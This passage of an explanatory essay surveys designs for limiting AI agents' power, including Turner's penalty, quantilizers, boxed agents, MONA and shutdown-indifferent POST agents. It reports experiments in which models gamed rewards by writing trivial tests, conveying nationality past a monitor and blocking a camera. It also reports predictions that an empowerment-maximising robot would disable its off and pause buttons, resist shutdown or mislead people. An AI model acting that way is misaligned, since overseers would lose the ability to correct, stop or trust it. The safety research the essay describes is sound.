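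*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will*, a LessWrong post, gives more natural examples. An agent can care about not having been the first to defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. This preference concerns how the agent has behaved rather than the final score. The post also describes a chess program that searches only legal moves. It plays far better than any human but will never try to hack its way out of the game. An agent can therefore be very capable within a limited scope without grabbing resources outside it.

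Turner's own formula shows the same thing. In a fixed environment, R_AUP assigns a number to each action in each state, so it is a reward function, and an agent that maximises its discounted total is a utility maximiser. Shah and Krakovna don't dispute that a designer can write the penalty down, but they doubt that this particular function leads to the behaviour Turner described.

It is still an open question whether a simple utility function would produce the right behaviour. A function that gives a utility of 1 for the right behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because the designer must already know the right behaviour in every situation. If the factory robot faced just 20 yes-or-no decisions, there would be more than a million possible policies, and the designer would have to pick out the right one. A useful formula has to be much shorter than such a list, and it has to give sensible results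 in cases the designer never thought of, such as those involving repairs and steel suppliers.

Turner was never confident that the penalty could be written down. In 2020 he gave a 25% chance that there is a simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe, even if designers could be sure that an AI would pursue whatever reward function they wrote. He later compared the penalty he had wanted to a rule for a walker who stands 1,050 feet above sea level and may explore freely, but only on land between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. The agent should be free to use the resources it has and be penalised heavily only for leaving a similar range of power. He admitted that his equations didn't capture this and doubted that anything simple would.

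A ceiling on V*, the most literal version of Turner's comparison, would fail because V* rises whenever an agent follows its best plan through steps that earn nothing. Each such step multiplies V* by 1/γ. If each step takes a day and γ is 0.9, V* rises by 23% after two days and 37% after three. A ceiling one third above the starting level, as in his comparison, would therefore allow two days of preparation and forbid a third, whatever the purpose.

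### The strawberry test

Krakovna wanted evidence that an agent with the own-goal penalty could do something useful. The only published trial of the finished formula, the off-switch level, couldn't provide this, because an agent there can't both accept shutdown and finish its task. She proposed an environment that allows three kinds of behaviour:

- The agent puts a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world.
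- It puts a strawberry on a plate and takes over the world as well.
- It does nothing.

To pass, the agent has to show the first behaviour for some values of λ. It fails if it switches straight from taking over to doing nothing as λ rises. Turner agreed that the formula needed experiments of this kind, and suggested a related gridworld as a good project for someone new to AI safety. Nobody appears to have published results from running the strawberry test.

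A calculation on paper gives some idea of what a run might find. Suppose a strawberry on the plate is worth 1, and γ is 0.996. The agent succeeds 95% of the time if it leaves the world alone and 99.9% of the time if it takes over first, which takes one extra step. Before it can place the strawberry, it has to go through some preparatory steps that earn nothing, such as reaching for it. The takeover and the preparation can come in any order. Turner's finished formula then gives:

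| Preparatory steps | Takes over | Only places the strawberry | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ below 0.045 | λ from 0.045 to 0.94 | λ above 0.94 |
| 30 | λ below 0.030 | Never | λ above 0.030 |

With one preparatory step, the agent passes for a wide range of λ, so the failure Krakovna feared doesn't happen in every case. The formula works here because the task is small and controlling the world adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of success. With 30 steps, the agent fails as she predicted. In this example, no value of λ is safe once the task needs 21 steps.

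The takeover gives the agent the same power in both rows. The rows differ only in the amount of ordinary preparation, and each step of preparation incurs a penalty of about λ, the same as seizing the world. Passing a short version of the test would therefore be weak evidence that the formula limits power. A more informative test would give the agent a long legitimate task and a quick route to control, and check whether any value of λ gets the strawberry onto the plate.

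## Limiting an agent without measuring its power

Several other designs do not measure the agent's power, and so avoid the penalty that Turner's formula puts on ordinary preparation. They limit how unusual the agent's plans can be, shorten the period over which it earns reward, make it indifferent to how long it runs, or measure people's power instead.

### Choosing among plans that people might make

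A quantilizer picks at random from the best of a set of ordinary actions. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The designer starts with a base distribution, which gives every possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person would choose it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, favouring actions that are more probable under the base distribution. If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q gets smaller, it behaves more like a maximizer.

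Discarding the lower-ranked actions makes the remaining ones more likely, but never more than 1/q times as likely as before. This gives a limit on harm:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

Suppose q is 0.01 and a person doing the job would cause a catastrophe one time in a million. The quantilizer would then cause a catastrophe at most one time in ten thousand. The risk equals that maximum if every catastrophic plan ranks in the top 1%, as we would expect from the argument about power. Taylor also showed that quantilization is the best of the strategies that keep harm within this kind of limit.

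A designer can use a quantilizer without identifying the harmful plans or defining power, but has to trust the base distribution. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, explains that the original guarantee assumes that anything the utility function leaves out can only make an outcome worse. The guarantee also relies on people rarely making the mistakes that the designer forgot to penalise. If one manager in a hundred would dump waste in a river to save money, and those plans score highest, a quantilizer with q set to 0.01 will dump waste every time.

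Quantilizing restricts only actions that people would rarely take. In the factory example, most managers load vans and repair machines, so a quantilizer can do both freely. But if 5% of managers would expand the factory and their plans score best, the top 1% of plans all include expansion, and the quantilizer always expands.

The limit applies equally to rare good ideas, which makes a quantilizer less useful in ordinary work. If one manager in 100,000 would think of a brilliant way to run the factory, the quantilizer has at most a one in 1,000 chance of using it.

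Quantilizing may also prevent an agent from handing its job to something more dangerous. An agent that only needs a good enough result could build a maximizer to produce it. A quantilizer will seldom do this if its base distribution gives that action a very low probability. However, the action becomes less unusual as people delegate their own work to powerful AI systems more often.

The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 independent decisions is about 63%. The person the agent imitates would have had a 1% chance over the same period.

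Quantilizing is riskier when decisions build on each other. Suppose a takeover needs three unusual steps, and a person would take each with a probability of one in a hundred, so the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 can make every step certain, and therefore the takeover. Over n steps, the most the agent can multiply the probability of a sequence grows from 1/q to 1/qⁿ. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

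A designer can restore the original limit by quantilizing once, over complete plans, but then the agent gets only one round of selection for the entire job. Choosing the best of about a hundred human plans once a year improves on human work far less than choosing the best of a hundred options every hour.

### Ending the reward when the door opens

Another way to make power useless to an agent is to end its reward before power could increase it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door to leave. The agent can't affect the outside world until then, and by that time its reward for the episode is settled, so taking over the world wouldn't increase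 that reward even if the agent knew how to do it.

As the agent learns how its surroundings work, it might wrongly conclude that its reward depends on events outside the room, which would give it a reason to influence them. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models of the world that need little computer memory. They assume that any accurate model with such a false belief needs more memory than the true model, since it has to represent the outside world as well. They then prove that, with a strong enough preference for small models, the agent will very probably reach a point after which it plans only with harmless ones. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would.

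Both results describe the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the period before that. They expect the agent to learn that it gets no more reward once the door is open well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans for it. Their evidence for the assumption about memory is indirect. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment.

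The algorithm needs far too much computation to run, and even a workable version could only give advice. It could plan a delivery route or diagnose a broken machine, but a person would have to drive the van and do the repair. The agent also benefits from answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal, so that the operator gets better at judging its answers. They consider a bad answer a safe failure because people can find the fault and try again, but that holds only if nobody has already carried out a plan that can't be undone.

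### Rewarding one step at a time

Sealing an agent in a room isn't practical for most jobs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the agent's horizon much further but let it work on longer tasks. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task strengthens the actions that led up to it. Under MONA, each action is judged only by the score for its own step:

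score = immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help with the rest of the task. Loading its van earns the robot no immediate reward, but the overseer can see why a loaded van is useful and approve. The overseer has no reason to approve of a step towards seizing the warehouse next door.

Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, argued in 2020 that the own-goal penalty leaves an agent able only to grab immediate reward. In MONA, the agent still seeks only immediate reward, but that reward reflects an overseer's judgment of which steps will help later. This also improves on listing the useful steps in advance, because the overseer can judge new ideas as they come up.

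MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent sets up a trick at one step and gets rewarded for it at a later one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now, for example by making a bad action look good to a human rater.

They tested the method in three environments, giving both kinds of agent the same feedback. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, on two-step tasks.

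In the coding environment, the model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered little of the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and then programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on separate, good tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think this changed how it learned.

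In the loan environment, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to grant the loan, using only the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality indirectly. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more sceptically than a Welsh applicant's, although the facts were identical. Its score rose above what is possible without knowing nationality, and fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The MONA model scored about as well as a fair decision-maker could, and changing the nationality made no difference.

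This result is weaker evidence about evading monitors than it may seem. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the outcome was much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality.

The other environment was a small gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole, but the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed one box in, as intended. Its approval came from the value of a policy that already behaved well, so the researchers had effectively solved the problem before they trained the agent. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even with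 a lot of noise, some horizons let it do the task well without blocking the camera.

Approval must be based on a prediction, not on what happens. When the researchers based it on the results of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task, the model again learned to smuggle nationality into its summary, this time through the tone. The copy responded to the tone, and the summary received approval because the result was good.

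Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the true value of the best possible continuation, the MONA agent follows the best policy for the original task, so MONA would remove none of the danger. In the factory that can expand, expansion would score 900 and a day's work 820, so the robot would expand just as it does under ordinary training. Any restraint has to come from the overseer withholding approval. An owner can withhold approval from an expansion, or approve a repair, without a formula that separates the two. Turner's factory manager relied on the same kind of judgement.

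The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it, but they prove that the agent will do at least as well as an expert whose predictions supply the approval. They advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought people could still catch and correct those systems' mistakes, but they wrote this well before the attack on Hugging Face.

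The size of a step also matters, because a single step that includes sending a program to a thousand computers could do great harm. Farquhar and colleagues say each step has to be well below the size at which the agent could do something unacceptably dangerous, but they don't know how small that would be for a very capable system. MONA also doesn't remove goals a model already has from earlier training. It gives the model no new reason to pursue them over many steps, but the model might do so anyway.

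### Indifference to shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents that don't care how long they run. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens from when the agent starts until it shuts down. The agent may strongly prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, for example because it contains more paperclips, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths and so chooses between them at random.

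No ordinary utility function can produce this pattern. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function that values paperclips, and is indifferent between a short run with 2 paperclips and a long run with 3. Adding a hundred paperclips to the long run would make it prefer the long run, whereas a POST agent would still choose at random. Thornley drops the usual requirement that an agent can rank all its options, because agents that meet it usually have some reason to cause or prevent their own shutdown.

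In the real world, agents seldom choose directly between a run of known length and another. They choose actions that change the odds. Thornley and colleagues argue that a POST agent would be neutral, meaning that it would never pay to make one length more likely than another. The factory shows how this differs from maximising. Suppose the robot has started by expanding, which earns nothing on the first day and 100 on each later day. There is an even chance that people will switch it off after one day or after five, and for 5 points it can raise the chance of a five-day run to 90%. Ignoring discounting, the totals are:

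| | Runs for one day | Runs for five days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the odds alone | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| Pays to change the odds | −5 | 395 | 355 |

The trade lowers the agent's score by 5 points in both columns but raises its average. An ordinary maximiser accepts the trade because it goes by the average, while a neutral agent declines because it compares runs of equal length.

Thornley and colleagues train agents towards this with a reward function called DReST. The agent repeats the same task many times in a series, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. For collecting a coin, the reward is

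λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current run, N is how often the chosen length has already come up in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and has nothing to do with the penalty weight. Take λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths. If the agent has made three long runs and one short one, its fifth run earns 0.9 times the normal reward if it is long and about 1.11 times if it is short. The agent can't tell how many runs it has already made, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose the length at random each time and then collect as much as it can.

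In the main experiment, an agent moved around a small gridworld with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasted 4 steps unless the agent pressed a button that added 4 more. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward:

| | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| Usefulness | 0.936 | 0.900 |

Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is, with a maximum of 1 for an even split. An agent that presses the button about 97% of the time scores 0.199. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. DReST agents learned to collect coins about as fast as the others.

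The usefulness score understates how much value the agent loses, because it doesn't count coins that the agent misses by stopping early. The agent collects the coin worth 3 in the best long run and the coin worth 2 in the best short run. An agent that splits its runs evenly between the two therefore averages 2.5, while one that always presses the button gets 3. Thornley and colleagues don't expect a deployed agent to stop at random in this way, since its actions would only change the odds of shutdown.

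Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11 between the lengths, when one length's coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other's. Thornley and colleagues argue that even an agent with a biased choice would be unlikely to give anything up to bias it further, much as someone happy to settle a question with a coin toss wouldn't pay to load the coin. They admit that this argument is somewhat speculative. Their agents learned simple tables of actions in worlds without chance, so the experiments didn't test whether an agent that chooses lengths at random will refuse to give something up to change the odds.

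POST doesn't limit power as such. In the factory example, the robot expands because expansion produces more paperclips in a five-day run, and the same reasoning would apply to taking over other factories. People can still switch it off if they notice in time and its actions haven't made this impossible. Thornley and colleagues assume that resisting shutdown always serves the agent's goal less well than some alternative that allows it. That seems reasonable if the agent has to take extra steps to guard a switch, but less certain if it takes over a power station for the electricity and the switch is inside. The assumption then holds only if the agent could serve its goal better by getting electricity in a way that leaves the switch within people's reach.

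### Measuring people's power instead

Krakovna objected that Turner's penalty measures the AI's attainable utility, but people should care about their own. Heitzig and Potham (2025) apply a similar idea in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their robot's only objective is to keep people able to achieve a wide range of goals, now and later, and it never tries to work out which goals they have.

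For each goal that a person might have, the robot estimates the probability V that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power is then

W = log₂ (the sum of V² over all the possible goals)

Someone who can bring about either of two results for certain has a power of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With 16 such results, their power is 4 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. If the person can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, they can achieve any one of the four results with a probability of 1/2. The squares add up to 4 × 1/4 = 1, so their power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

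The robot combines everyone's power in a way that favours the people who have the least. For each person it takes 1 divided by the sum inside the logarithm, adds these numbers up, and tries to keep the total low. If two people each have one choice between two certain results, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking away one person's choice raises that person's number to 1, so the total stays above 1 however much power the other person gains. The robot also picks better actions with higher probability rather than always picking the best one, in case the measure misses something important.

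Because the robot allows for human error, it doesn't try to offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number is about e^β − 1, where β describes how reliably the person picks what they want. When β is 2, that is about 6 options. They also predict that the robot would check before doing something irreversible, since asking for confirmation leaves the person in charge for longer. In one simple model, where the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, the robot asks twice and then obeys.

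They tested the objective in a gridworld where a locked door separates a person from part of the map. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This is a good example of preparation without a specified task, since the robot's steps were useful only because of what the person could do afterwards. But the gridworld had only one person and nothing the robot could take from them.

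Heitzig and Potham predict less reassuring behaviour in other situations. An assistant that makes people more powerful has a reason to keep itself running, so they expect it to disable a button that would destroy it, unless people are very unlikely to press it. It may also disable the pause button if it considers itself helpful enough. It might mislead people about how others will behave if that improves the overall outcome. It might also do research whose results only it can understand, and so become more powerful than the people it serves without aiming to.

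Measurement errors could do more damage. Suppose a person can reliably achieve 2 of 16 possible goals, which gives them 1 bit of power. The robot replaces their tools with a machine that has 16 buttons, one for each goal. If the robot believes they can operate the machine perfectly, it measures a rise to 4 bits. But if they actually get the result they want only a quarter of the time, the sum is 16 × 1/16 = 1, and their power has fallen to zero. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which a robot learns an inaccurate but convenient model of people, and they call for independent attempts to break the design.

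Evidence from current AI assistants suggests that this kind of loss may be hard to see. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that severe disempowerment occurs in a small share of real conversations, but that at current levels of use, thousands of potentially disempowering conversations happen every day. It also warns that training assistants to satisfy users in the short term may weaken people in the long term. Someone who relies on an assistant for every decision can appear to achieve more goals than before, but lose most of that ability when the assistant fails. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even against people's power, so that it has a reason to reduce people's dependence on it.

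*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a later version, derives much of the formula from a list of properties that a measure of power should have. For example, adding someone with unlimited power to the population shouldn't change the total. This better justifies the formula's shape, but the robot still needs an accurate model of how people behave, and Heitzig and Potham leave the experiments to a companion paper.

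### Preparing for a task without gaining control

These designs handle the factory and van cases, on which the own-goal penalty failed, as follows:

| Design | Load a van or repair a machine | Expand the factory or take control | What separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Yes | Only if enough people would do it | How common each plan is among people |
| Boxed agent | Gives advice only | Gives advice only | The end of the episode |
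| MONA | If the overseer approves each step | If the overseer approves each step | The overseer's judgement |
| POST | Yes | Yes, if it serves the goal | Nothing, but people should still be able to switch it off |
| Human power | If it gives people more options | If it seems to give people more options | The robot's model of people |

MONA comes closest to what Turner wanted for an agent that acts in the world. The robot can earn reward for a long series of preparatory steps, and the overseer can withhold reward from a step that brings more control than the job needs. This works only while the overseer understands what each step is for, so it protects least against the systems whose power would be most dangerous. A quantilizer doesn't need anyone to watch each step, but Farquhar and colleagues consider it hard to choose the right fraction or the right base distribution, and the limit on harm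 loosens quickly over a long job.

When these designs distinguish a repair from a takeover, they mostly use information about people, such as what people usually do, would approve of or can manage for themselves. Impact measures were meant to need as little of this information as possible. The boxed agent design avoids needing it by keeping the agent out of ordinary work, and POST does so by not distinguishing repairs from takeovers at all. For that reason, Thornley and colleagues present POST as a second line of defence for agents whose goals turn out wrong.

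That also makes POST easier to combine with other methods. The DReST factor can multiply any reward function, so a designer could in principle apply it to the objective based on human power, which might otherwise lead a robot to disable its own pause button. Combining DReST with MONA would be harder, because DReST makes reward depend on how long the whole run lasts, while MONA is supposed to ignore what happens after the current step.

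None of the experiments with MONA, DReST or the human-power objective gave an agent both a long, legitimate job and a quick route to control over people. The camera gridworld comes closest because its agent can disable the thing that limits it, but the most the agent can gain is one extra point.
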